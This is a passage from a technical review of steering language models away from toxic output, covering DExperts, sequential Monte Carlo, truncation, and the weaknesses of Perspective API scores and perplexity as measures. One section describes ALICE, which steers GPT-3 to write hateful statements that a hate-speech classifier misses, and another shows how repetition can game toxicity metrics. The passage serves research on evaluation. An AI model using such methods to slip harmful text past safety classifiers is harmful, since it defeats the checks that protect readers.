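Both safe texts get the same total factor, so they keep their original proportions of 0.05 to 0.45, and A has a probability of 0.100. Odds and probability give the same result here because a finished text leaves almost no doubt about whether it is safe. Raising α to 2 would still give A a probability of 0.100 for whole texts, but token-by-token sampling would lower it to 0.0002. Token-by-token sampling lowers A's probability at the first step, and the factor of 820 that should compensate applies only after the sampler has chosen A, so it can only favour the safe ending over the unsafe one.

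In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) prompted a LLaMA model with "The Fed says" and banned words of more than five letters by removing any token that would break the rule. The model wrote "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and got stuck, because "mortg" already has five letters and almost any natural continuation would make the word too long.

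Chan and colleagues measured the same gap for a product of two prompts. They wanted GPT-2 to name people who were both physicists and authors, so they multiplied its probabilities after "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They generated 200 completions and scored each twice, once with the product rescaled at every token and once by multiplying the probabilities of the complete strings. The token-level score favoured phrases like "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after both prompts, while the whole-string score favoured "Carl Sagan". They then compared both scores with GPT-2's probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-string score and 0.090, indistinguishable from zero, for the token-level score.

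This comparison uses one pair of prompts and probably exaggerates the difference. Beam search on the token-level score produced the 200 completions, so they all scored fairly well on it, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation. Still, "a great guy" is clearly not what the product was meant to yield.

### Carrying several partial texts forward

Throwing away unsafe texts after generating them gives exactly the right distribution, but becomes hopeless if only one text in a million qualifies. Sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that statisticians developed for other problems, approximates the same result by discarding poor texts while they are still short. It keeps a set of partial texts, called particles, and gives each a weight that starts at 1. Applied to logit arithmetic, it repeats these steps:

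1. **Extend.** Draw the next token of each partial text from the steered distribution, as usual.
2. **Reweight.** Multiply the partial text's weight by Z(s), the total that the sampler has just divided by.
3. **Resample.** Draw a new set of the same size from the current one, in proportion to the weights, and give all its members equal weight. Promising texts now appear several times and poor ones disappear.

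Programs usually skip the last step until the weights have become very uneven, because resampling too often leaves many copies of the same text.

If we sample ten partial texts from the tree using the rule that scores only the current token, on average five will begin with A and five with B. At the second token, each A text gets a weight of 0.1 and each B text a weight of 0.9. The A texts then have 0.5 of the total weight of 5.0, which is the correct share of one tenth.

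Lew and colleagues used this method on the prompt about the Fed and got a completion that began "it will buy $100B in debt per month", without reaching a dead end. They say it takes about as much computation as beam search. Their program stores the model's internal vectors for beginnings that several partial texts share, so it doesn't process the same tokens twice. Beam search looks for the single most probable text, and a wider beam tends to find very short answers. With a wide beam, the best completion of "The Fed says" was "no". Lew and colleagues' method instead gets closer to the intended distribution with more computation.

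The approximation becomes exact as the number of partial texts grows, but the number needed for a good approximation rises exponentially with the divergence between the target and the distribution that proposes the tokens. The overshoot in DExperts is an example. In the tree with labelling errors, Z(s) is about 82 after A and 11 after B, which is just enough to raise A's share from 0.014 to 0.10. But the steered distribution proposes A only once in about 70 draws, so most runs with ten partial texts would contain no A to reweight.

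Better estimates of a partial text's future score reduce the number of partial texts needed. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train twist functions to make these estimates. A twist function does the same job as FUDGE's predictor, except that the weights can correct its mistakes. Zhao and colleagues use these functions to generate reviews of varied sentiment, among other tasks. Loula and colleagues consider this training burdensome because each task needs its own, so they instead use programs that check the partial text.

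The experiments separate the effect of the correction from that of the extra checks. The tasks were to state the goal of a planning problem in a formal language, propose drug-like molecules, and write SQL database queries. The table gives scores between 0 and 1, and the methods that use several partial texts use ten.

| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | SQL queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.531 |
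| Grammar enforced at each token | 0.086 | 0.189 | 0.559 |
| Same, with corrected weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.597 |
| Full method, with extra checks and resampling | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.620 |

Correcting the weights improved the SQL queries by nearly four points and helped with molecules, but did not help with planning goals. Most of the large gains in the last row came from new information. For planning goals, for example, the extra check simulated the correct plan and tested whether the stated goal fitted the outcome. Loula and colleagues describe the gains from the correction as modest, and suggest that the bias may be milder for code than for ordinary language.

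Chan and colleagues found an effect of similar size when they multiplied the probabilities of one model under two prompts. On a task of sorting words alphabetically, Phi-4 scored 26.2 per cent with the first prompt and 25.7 per cent with the second. The product rescaled at each token also scored 26.2 per cent, while the product with sequential Monte Carlo scored 28.5 per cent. The difference is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the figures.

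The extra running time is considerable. For Llama 3.1 8B, Chan and colleagues measured these times per answer on another task, which was to write structured data:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.33 |
| Product of two prompts, rescaled at each token | 1.93 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 partial texts | 4.62 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 75 partial texts | 19.54 |

Combining models with different vocabularies took far longer (76 to 155 seconds with ten partial texts) because the program had to work byte by byte. Loula and colleagues report that the extra checks rarely add more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but that figure excludes the work of generating ten texts instead of one.

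These tests used grammars and prompts rather than toxicity experts, and several of the models were instruction-tuned. They make it plausible that token-by-token DExperts departs noticeably from its whole-text target, but they don't show by how much. Applying the method to DExperts would also raise a new difficulty, because the ratio of two models' probabilities has no upper limit, whereas a grammar's score never exceeds 1. A few partial texts with enormous ratios could then outweigh all the others, and if texts can be any length, the total weight might not be finite.

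### What truncation rules out

Weights can correct for texts that the sampler draws too rarely but not for texts it never draws, so the proposal must give some probability to every text that the target allows. Truncation violates this condition. DExperts removes every token outside the base model's nucleus, FUDGE considers only the top 200 tokens, and contrastive decoding removes tokens that fail its plausibility constraint. If a text's next token is removed at any step, the sampler cannot produce that text, whatever the experts' scores.

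Truncation excludes more of the base model's distribution as texts get longer. With p at 0.9, the nucleus may drop up to a tenth of the probability at each token, so a 20-token text sampled from the full base model could have as little as a 12 per cent chance (0.9^20) of staying inside the nucleus throughout. Many of the excluded texts are nonsense from the tail, which is why truncation helps, but others are texts the user wanted.

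After A in the tree, the unsafe ending has a probability of exactly 0.9. It fills the nucleus by itself, and truncation removes the safe ending. Once the sampler has drawn A, the text will be unsafe at any steering strength. The share of unsafe texts then equals the share that begin with A:

| Rule, with truncation to the nucleus at p = 0.9 | Unsafe texts |
|---|---|
| Judging only the current token | 50% |
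| Predictor that is exact for the full base model | 10% |
| DExperts with ideal experts, α = 1 | 1.2% |

Without truncation, all three rules would have produced only safe texts. With truncation, the overshoot helps, because DExperts gives A a lower probability than conditioning requires and so rarely reaches the point where no safe option remains. The predictor fails because it was trained on complete texts from the full base model, so it doesn't account for truncation. A predictor trained on truncated samples would give A a probability of zero.

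Sequential Monte Carlo would also remove the unsafe texts, since any text that began with A would end up with a weight near zero. But it would return only texts that begin with B, however many partial texts the program carried, so it would miss the safe texts that begin with A, which make up a tenth of what the user asked for. Contrastive decoding's constraint happens to keep those texts, because with h at 0.1 the cut-off after A is 0.09 and the safe ending has a probability of 0.10.

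## What the toxicity and fluency measurements can show

Almost every comparison between steering methods uses two automatic measures, toxicity scores from Perspective API and the perplexity of the output under another language model. A program can compute both for hundreds of thousands of texts, but human readers don't always agree with the results. They disagree with the toxicity scores more often once a method has removed most of the toxic text.

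### Automatic scores and human ratings

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web text, and tried three ways of making it less toxic, alone and in combination:

- They trained the model again without the documents that Perspective API scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22 per cent of the documents.
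- They filtered the output. The program generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier rated below 0.01 for toxicity, or the lowest-rated one if none qualified.
- They steered the model with PPLM.

They then chose 300 continuations per setting, deliberately including many with high scores, and had at least three people judge whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. The table gives the toxicity probability for continuations of two lengths on non-toxic prompts, and the rank correlation between Perspective API's scores and the human ratings. A correlation of 1 means that both put the continuations in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

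| Setting | 20 tokens | Up to 100 tokens, whole sentences | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Filtered training data (0.05) | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Filtered output | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Filtered data and output | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The methods did reduce toxicity. Average human toxicity ratings fell roughly in line with the average toxicity scores, so the scores are a fair guide to large differences between methods.

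The measurements are a worse guide to small differences. The usual test stops each continuation after 20 tokens, sometimes in the middle of a word, which can cut a harmless word down to "ass". The model trained on filtered data had a toxicity probability of 0.17 on this test, but 0.04 when the continuations were longer and ended at a full sentence. Filtering the data reduced measured toxicity by about three fifths on the usual test and about nine tenths on the longer one.

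Results for the same method also vary between research groups. PPLM nearly halved the toxicity probability here, and Gehman and colleagues had reported a drop from 0.48 to 0.17 on GPT-2. Liu and colleagues, who used PPLM as a baseline for DExperts, found almost no effect. A baseline's score depends partly on how much effort went into tuning it. Welbl and colleagues, for example, searched for the step size and number of gradient steps that removed the most toxicity, and settled on 15 steps per token.

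### Why false alarms take over

Among continuations that scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic after detoxification than before. With the strongest methods, most of these texts were harmless. A description of a Belgian-style ale scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass lessons scored 0.95.

This would happen even if the scorer stayed equally accurate. Suppose that 4 per cent of a model's texts are toxic, and that the scorer flags 80 per cent of toxic texts and 1 per cent of harmless ones. It correctly flags 3.2 per cent of all texts and wrongly flags about 1 per cent, so roughly three quarters of the flagged texts are toxic. If a steering method then removes 90 per cent of the toxic texts, the correct flags fall to 0.32 per cent of all texts, while the false ones stay at about 1 per cent. About a quarter of the flagged texts are then toxic. The share of texts flagged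 has fallen by 68 per cent, although the method removed 90 per cent of the toxic texts.

False alarms can therefore make a good method look worse than it is. A method can also improve its score without helping anyone by avoiding harmless words that the scorer rates as toxic. False alarms tend to involve particular words, such as "gay". That word appeared in 4.1 per cent of the standard model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2 per cent of those from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. One of the researchers read 50 such texts and judged about a third to be harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear.

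The scores are also easy to misread as probabilities. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalised them on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. In a collection with a different proportion of toxic texts, a score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the texts with that score are toxic.

Human ratings have limits too. Welbl and colleagues found only moderate agreement between raters, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Their raters were unsure how to treat sarcasm, quoted insults, educational text about sex, and rudeness about Nazis. A gap of a few points between two methods could depend on how raters were instructed to handle these cases.

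### What detoxification does to dialects

Text in African American English gets higher toxicity scores than similar text in other dialects. In a sample of tweets that Welbl and colleagues scored, 27.9 per cent of those in African American English scored above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 15.4 per cent of those in White-Aligned English. When they used such tweets as prompts for the standard model, the toxicity probability was 0.72 for African American English and 0.59 for White-Aligned English. Human raters found the continuations about equally toxic, with average ratings of 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, though with 100 texts per group, the test could have missed a small difference.

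A steering method trained on labels with the same bias will avoid the dialect along with the insults. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested this on GPT-2 Medium with DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter that kept the least toxic of ten samples. They first measured each steered model's perplexity on non-toxic, human-written tweets. One set was in White-Aligned English, another expressed the same content in African American English, and a third mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

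PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. Raising GeDi's exponent ω increased this ratio to almost 400.

A few words can dominate the figure of 400, so it exaggerates the harm to generated text. GeDi raises its class probabilities to an exponent ω, which is 30 by default, and this can lower the relative probability of a word early in a text by a factor of about 10^30. In a 20-token tweet, one such word multiplies the perplexity by 10^(30/20), or about 32, even if the model predicts the other 19 tokens as well as before. Perplexity was nearly infinite at the default ω, so Xu and colleagues used 0.3 for their main perplexity comparison.

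Their test with human readers is more informative. They took the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, generated 30 more tokens with each method, and had three crowdworkers compare every result with unsteered GPT-2's. All the methods reduced toxicity, but only DAPT preserved fluency. More than 80 per cent of the workers found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt. Every method did worse on African American English than on White-Aligned English, and workers preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half as often. GeDi continued the White-Aligned English version of one opening with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the African American English version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

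Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used for steering. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for those groups become associated with toxicity. Some of the damage comes from applying models trained on news comments to tweets, but that doesn't explain why the damage is greater for one dialect than the other.

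This test didn't include DExperts. Its expert and anti-expert were trained on the same Jigsaw collection, so the anti-expert probably assigns too much probability to words typical of African American English. Truncating to the base model's nucleus would prevent output as broken as GeDi's, but it wouldn't remove the bias.

### What perplexity on human text can miss

Perplexity can also stay low while a model stops writing about a subject almost entirely. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters that reject whole texts. Suppose a filter redraws every text it dislikes but lets a rejected text through with a small probability ε, so that it never runs forever. The filtered system then produces any given text x with probability

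P'(x) = P(x) × c(x) / Z,

where P(x) is the base model's probability, c(x) is 1 for accepted texts and ε for the others, and Z is the overall share of texts accepted. Z is at most 1, so P'(x) is at least ε × P(x). For a text of n tokens, the average negative log-probability per token can therefore rise by at most −log(ε) / n.

With ε at one in 100 million and n at 500, the limit is 0.037 nats per token, which raises perplexity by less than 4 per cent. A filter that rejected every article about actresses would stay within this limit. The system would almost never write such articles, but its perplexity on them would be nearly normal.

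The rise in perplexity is small because the filter penalises each document once, and perplexity averages that penalty over all the document's tokens. GeDi and PPLM change the probabilities at every token, which is why the dialect gap showed up so clearly for them. A large rise in perplexity on a group's text is therefore good evidence of harm, but the lack of a rise is only weak evidence that there is none.

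Readers who judge only a model's output can miss the same loss of predictive ability. Welbl and colleagues found that strict filtering of the training data changed human ratings of grammar, clarity and consistency by at most 4 percentage points. Yet the filtered model predicted web text about as well as a model less than a third its size. On LAMBADA, which tests the use of long-range context, accuracy fell from 50.1 to 34.9 per cent.

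### Perplexity of generated text under a related model

Most steering papers report the perplexity of the steered model's output under another model, usually a larger one from the same family. The DExperts tests, for example, used GPT-2 XL.

*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) splits this measure into two parts. If G is the distribution of generated texts and R is that of the scoring model, then

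average of −log R(x) = H(G) + D(G‖R), for texts x drawn from G.

H(G) is the entropy of the generated texts, which measures their variety, and D(G‖R) is the KL divergence of the generator from the scoring model. Perplexity is the exponential of their sum, per token. Neither term measures quality, and perplexity falls if the texts become less varied or more like what the scoring model would write.

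The earlier example, "The new neighbour is", shows both effects. Let the scoring model give "friendly" a probability of 0.50, "quiet" 0.30 and "trash" 0.20:

| Generator | Entropy | Divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same probabilities as the scorer | 1.03 | 0 | 2.80 |
| Always "friendly" | 0 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| Always "quiet" | 0 | 1.20 | 3.33 |

"Friendly" and "quiet" are equally good continuations, and always choosing either one is equally monotonous. But always choosing "friendly" gives the best perplexity and always choosing "quiet" gives the worst, because the scoring model assigns "friendly" a higher probability.

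A scorer from the same family as the base model makes this bias worse. The unsteered model learned from the same web pages as the scorer, so it starts close to it, and almost any steering increases the divergence. DExperts with large experts raised perplexity from 25.45 to 32.41, an increase of about 0.24 nats per token, or nearly 5 nats over a 20-token continuation. Removing only the 3 or 4 per cent of continuations that were toxic would hardly have changed the average, so the steering must also have changed much of the harmless text. Perplexity can't show whether that text became worse or just less typical of GPT-2. Crowdworkers found DExperts as fluent as GPT-2, which suggests that most of the changed text was just less typical.

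Perplexity is noisier for short texts. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 Large to compute the perplexity of 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. The values should have been similar if perplexity measured quality, but most passages shorter than 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and longer ones scored lower. Repeating the last five tokens of each passage 12 times lowered the average from 412 to 8. In another test, removing only the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280.

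The continuations in the detoxification tests were cut off at 20 tokens, so many lack a final full stop. The short length and missing full stops affect every method in a table, so they distort comparisons between methods less than they distort absolute scores. Scoring a continuation together with its prompt also gives the scorer more context. Still, a few odd texts could change an average a lot. For the Wikipedia passages, the standard deviation was 3,546, more than eight times the mean.

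Reporting diversity alongside perplexity doesn't fully solve the problem of repetitive text. According to *Generative Frontiers* (2026), researchers who study diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right, now also report the variety of words in each text. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that, for any two scores computed on each text separately and then averaged, a generator with at most two different outputs can match any optimal trade-off. A generator that only repeated two fluent documents with a rich vocabulary would therefore score better than a model that writes varied texts.

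A steered model could lower its toxicity probability by giving nearly the same continuation 25 times for each prompt. Suppose every prompt has a 2.9 per cent chance of a toxic continuation. With 25 independent attempts, the toxicity probability is 0.52. If a method draws one continuation and repeats it 25 times, the toxicity probability falls to 0.029, although each text is as likely to be toxic as before. Diversity therefore has to be measured across all the continuations of a prompt, and a drop in diversity makes a drop in toxicity harder to interpret. Measures that compare whole collections of texts, such as MAUVE, can detect this kind of repetition but have disagreed with human readers in other ways.

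### Text that fools the classifier

Toxicity scorers also miss toxic text, especially when it contains no rude words. To address this, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen*, a collection of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Half are meant to be toxic and half benign, and 98.2 per cent of all the statements contain no profanity or slurs. GPT-3 wrote each statement by continuing a list of toxic or benign example sentences.

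For about 14,000 statements, they used a form of logit arithmetic that they call ALICE. During beam search, it ranks candidates by

0.5 × log P(next token) + 0.5 × log P(class | text so far),

where GPT-3 supplies the first probability and a hate-speech classifier, HateBERT, the second. This is classifier guidance turned against the classifier. After a list of toxic examples, ALICE favours text that HateBERT considers benign. The result can be harmless, or it can be toxic in a way that HateBERT doesn't recognise.

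ALICE reduced toxicity in a test with 125 prompts. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the toxicity of text that followed toxic examples at 2.97 with ALICE and 3.75 without it. But in a separate sample of 8,960 statements labelled by people, HateBERT missed 59 per cent of the toxic statements written with ALICE, compared with 27 per cent of those written without it.

Using the same classifier to steer a model and to grade its output can overstate the reduction in toxicity. Suppose that steering halves the number of toxic texts, while the share of them that the classifier catches falls from 73 to 41 per cent. The number of toxic texts it flags then falls by 72 per cent, though the true reduction is 50 per cent. Welbl and colleagues avoided part of this problem by filtering output with one classifier and scoring it with another, but they used Perspective API both to choose their training data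 and to grade the resulting models.

The training labels for DExperts came from human annotators. Hartmann and colleagues say they came from Perspective API, and so overstate the link when they cite DExperts as an example of such circular evaluation. But Jigsaw organised the annotation and also trained Perspective API on similar comments, so DExperts and the API that scored it probably make some of the same mistakes. Even so, people who compared the two models' output also found DExperts less toxic than GPT-2.

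### The 2026 replication of DExperts

Surana and colleagues tested DExperts on GPT-2 Small with the original small expert and anti-expert, generating one 20-token continuation for each prompt from *RealToxicityPrompts*. They found that DExperts cut the toxic share of continuations from 4.2 per cent to zero. On prompts from ToxiGen, 1.5 per cent of the steered continuations scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. They describe the difference as a robustness gap between explicit and implicit hate.

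The unsteered figure of 4.2 per cent is useful because it measures the rate per continuation directly. It is close to the 3 or 4 per cent suggested by the older results, which were based on the worst of 25 attempts.

The drop to zero supports the original finding but doesn't show that DExperts eliminates toxicity. If none of n continuations is toxic, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That limit is 1 per cent for 300 continuations and 0.1 per cent for 3,000. Surana and colleagues don't report how many they generated. The toxicity probability that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-2 Large with small experts implies a rate of about 0.5 per cent. At that rate, a few hundred continuations could easily contain no toxic text.

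Surana and colleagues also changed the original settings. They lowered α from 2.0 to 1.5 because the text was repetitive and unnatural, and added a repetition penalty that they don't list for the unsteered model. They conclude that quality remained acceptable but report no measure of fluency.

Their conclusion about implicit hate is weaker still, because they didn't run unsteered GPT-2 on the ToxiGen prompts. If GPT-2 had produced toxic text 4.2 per cent of the time there too, DExperts would have removed nearly two thirds of it, but if the rate had been 1.5 per cent, DExperts would have had no effect. The prompts may not all have been hateful either. Surana and colleagues took them from a dataset field that they say contains openings likely to lead to toxic text. According to Hartvigsen and colleagues, that field holds the lists of example sentences given to GPT-3, and half of those lists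 are benign by design.

Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective API systematically misses implicit hate. The true toxicity rate on ToxiGen could therefore be well above 1.5 per cent, and a low score there could mean either that DExperts prevented the stereotype or that the API failed to detect it.

Better evidence for the gap comes from the ToxiGen test by Shao and colleagues, which had an unsteered baseline and used a different classifier. DExperts lowered the toxicity probability only from 0.54 to 0.48 in that test. If all prompts carried the same risk, that would be a drop from 3.1 to 2.6 per cent per continuation, a much smaller drop than on *RealToxicityPrompts*. This fits how the method works, since an anti-expert trained on openly abusive comments is unlikely to assign much more probability to a politely worded stereotype than to a harmless sentence.

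Surana and colleagues also report a "double penalty" on ToxiGen, where generation took 3.2 seconds, compared with 2.0 seconds on the ordinary prompts. The ToxiGen continuations were up to 30 tokens long instead of 20, so the time per token was almost the same, at 0.107 and 0.100 seconds. Longer prompts could account for the small remainder. Surana and colleagues suggest that DExperts does more computation on difficult prompts to find a safe continuation, but it runs the same three models once for every token, regardless of the prompt.

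The tenfold slowdown compared with unsteered GPT-2 is also due more to the program than to the method. Running three models of equal size should take about three times as long as running one, and Liu and colleagues measured a factor of two to three and a half.

### A scorer that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective API several times without version numbers, and it didn't announce every change. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect in February 2023 by rescoring *RealToxicityPrompts*, which Gehman and colleagues had scored before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. (They report a 49 per cent drop, but their counts give 46 per cent.) The number of full sentences in the most toxic quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

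Many of these changes were corrections. The older version scored "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" at 0.87, and the newer one scored it at 0.01. The score for a prompt beginning "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. But old and new results still can't be compared, because a model tested in 2023 could look less toxic than one tested in 2020 even if both had written the same text.

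Steering research was vulnerable to changes in the toxicity scorer because authors often copied baseline scores from earlier papers. The paper on UDDIA, a later method that also adjusts a model while it generates, took its baseline results from the DExperts paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the unchanged texts, UDDIA's average maximum toxicity fell from the published 0.332 to 0.236, but it compared less favorably with the baselines than it had in its own paper. Its original scores were more recent than theirs, so a newer, milder version of the scorer had probably already given it an advantage.

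The same happened on HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time. HELM was only about six months old, but rescoring its texts changed the share of toxic output for 13 of 37 models and altered 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd.

Scores in one table can be compared with each other if the researchers scored all the texts at the same time. Gehman and colleagues published a toxicity probability of 0.48 for GPT-2 Small in 2020, and Liu and colleagues published 0.52 for GPT-2 Large in 2021, but these scores don't show that GPT-2 Large is more toxic. Reusing the old prompt labels causes a further mismatch. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored only the continuations, models looked less toxic than when they also rescored the prompts and sorted them again into toxic and non-toxic.

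### After Perspective API

Perspective API closes at the end of 2026, and after that nobody will be able to rescore continuations with it or check a published score. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for higher usage limits in February and isn't offering direct help with moving to another service. Surana and colleagues give the free limit as one request per second. At that speed, rescoring the 250,000 continuations behind one row of the main DExperts table takes about three days.

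The loss affects many papers. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 that used or studied the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. They have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive remains a common reference for those texts, but it can't score the output of new steering methods, so future methods can't be placed exactly on the old scale.

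The available replacements for Perspective API have related problems. Detoxify is an open classifier that researchers can download and keep unchanged, but it was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so its scores reflect much of the same definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it tends to rate profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service can change while keeping the same name, as Perspective API did. Newer classifiers such as Llama Guard take a written definition of harmful text as part of their input. This makes them more flexible, but results from studies that use different definitions won't be comparable.

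Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions and calibrated scores. Applying this advice to the older steering methods depends on whether the generated texts survive. Pozzobon and colleagues could rescore DExperts, GeDi and PPLM only because Liu and colleagues had released the continuations. Later classifiers or new human readers can judge those same texts again.

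## What the results implied about a fixed base model, and later tests

Human readers confirmed that DExperts made GPT-2 less toxic and more positive without changing its weights. This suggested that base models in general already contain the wanted behaviour, and that steering only has to make it more probable. If so, a small adjustment that needs little compute should be enough even for a very large model. If the behaviour instead comes from the experts, steering should fail wherever the experts do.

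### Small experts, little data and familiar tokens

Very small models could steer large ones. A pair of the smallest GPT-2s detoxified a model six times their size, and a pair built from GPT-2 Large did the same for GPT-3 Ada. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) steered LLaMA models of up to 65 billion parameters with a scorer built from GPT-2 Small. At each step, the scorer rates the base model's k most likely tokens from 0 to 1, and the program adds each rating, times a constant, to that token's logit. Toxicity fell substantially while fluency and diversity held up, and on the largest model the scorer added only about 3 per cent to the computation. This is cleaner evidence than DExperts provides, because the scorer can only choose among tokens that LLaMA proposes, while a DExperts expert is a language model that could write the text itself.

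The experts also needed little data. Three minutes of training on about 650 toxic comments brought toxicity down to roughly GeDi's level. That few comments can't cover every form an insult takes, so the training presumably drew on a distinction GPT-2 had already learned. The self-diagnosis tests also suggest this, since larger GPT-2s recognised toxic text without being trained to do so.

DExperts picks every token from the base model's nucleus, so ordinary nucleus sampling could have produced the same text without the experts.

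### Why success alone proves little

For any behaviour, there is a logit shift that produces it. Let P be the base model's next-token distribution and Q any other distribution over the same vocabulary. Adding log Q(v) − log P(v) to the logit of each token v turns P into Q exactly. With the right shift, even an untrained network that gives every token the same probability would write like Shakespeare, but all the information about how Shakespeare wrote would come from the shift.

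Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) note in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that any fine-tuned model equals its base model reweighted by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Because the log of that ratio can always serve as the reward in the KL-penalty formula, a trained model's fit to the formula is not evidence that training merely reweighted what was already in the base model.

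Better evidence comes from how large the shift has to be, how much training it takes to obtain, and whether a shift taken from one model works on another. With a small shift, the base model still determines most of the text, and a shift that takes little training to obtain can add little that is new.

The nucleus argument also doesn't show that GPT-2 had a latent tendency to write the steered text, because permitted tokens can add up to a text that the model would practically never write. Suppose tokens beginning with the letter b hold 5 per cent of the probability at every step and always fall inside the nucleus. The chance that a 20-token continuation contains only those tokens is 0.05^20, or about 10⁻²⁶. A large enough bonus on them would produce such a text every time, using only tokens inside the nucleus.

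The relevant figure is the combined probability of all the texts that have the attribute, not the probability of any single text. At a perplexity of 25, close to that of GPT-2 Large's own output, even an ordinary 20-token continuation has a probability of only about 10⁻²⁸.

### The least shift an attribute requires

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) looked for the distribution that meets a strict requirement, such as that every text be positive, while staying as close as possible to the base model in KL divergence. That distribution is the base model conditioned on the requirement.

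If a base model's text meets a requirement with probability p, conditioning on that requirement makes each text that meets it 1/p times as probable, so the conditioned distribution's KL divergence from the base model is −ln p nats. Any other distribution over texts that meet the requirement has a larger divergence from the base model, and the difference equals its KL divergence from the conditioned distribution.

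The number p also has a practical meaning. Someone who draws unsteered texts until one qualifies will need 1/p attempts on average.

| Attribute | Share of the base model's texts | Least shift, in nats | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, after a harmless prompt | 95.8% | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Positive, after a prompt with 0 positive texts in 25 | at most 11.3% | at least 2.2 | at least 9 |
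| Contains "US" | 0.7% | 5.0 | 140 |
| Contains "amazing" | 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| Contains "amusing" | 0.006% | 9.7 | 17,000 |
| 20 tokens that all begin with b | 10⁻²⁴ % | 60 | 10²⁶ |

The first row uses the rate that Surana and colleagues measured for GPT-2 Small. That rate is an average over prompts, and some prompts need much more than 0.04 nats. A prompt that leads to toxic text half the time needs 0.69 nats.

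The second row concerns the negative prompts that Liu and colleagues used to test DExperts on sentiment. If the true chance of a positive continuation is p, the probability that none of 25 continuations is positive is (1 − p)^25. That falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.113, so 0.113 is the 95 per cent upper bound on p, and −ln 0.113 is about 2.2. The bound applies to a single prompt, and a few of the prompts selected from 100,000 openings probably had a higher p.

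The word frequencies in the next three rows are Khalifa and colleagues' figures for GPT-2.

Detoxifying the continuations of harmless prompts is therefore a very weak test of what a base model can do, since almost all of them are clean already. Reversing a prompt's sentiment takes at least 50 times as large a shift. DExperts reversed only 36 per cent of the continuations, however, and a partial reversal is less demanding. Raising an attribute's share from p to q requires at least

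q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) nats.

For a q of 0.36, that is 0.2 nats if p was 11 per cent and 1.0 nats if p was 1 per cent, or 5 to 25 times what complete detoxification needs.

These are minimums, and a real method can shift the distribution much further. In one of Khalifa and colleagues' tests, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write "very positive" text produced the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, in all 10,000 samples. Every sample met the requirement, but one sentence is a tiny part of all the positive text that GPT-2 can write, so the shift was far larger than −ln p.

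Rarer attributes were also harder to reach in practice. Khalifa and colleagues took a GPT-2 that wrote biographies and trained it towards the conditioned distribution for one profession at a time, with the added target that half the subjects be women. Sports biographies rose from 17.5 to 92.9 per cent of the output, art from 11.4 to 88.6, business from 10.1 to 82.4 and science from 1.2 to 74.7. The final share fell as −ln p rose from 1.7 nats for sports to 4.4 for science, although four cases can't establish a rule.

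### Whether the experts supply the behaviour

A competing interpretation is that the base model provides fluent, on-topic text and the experts provide the attribute. The sentiment results fit this fairly well, since on negative prompts the positive expert alone produced positive text more often than the full combination did, and steering without that expert barely worked.

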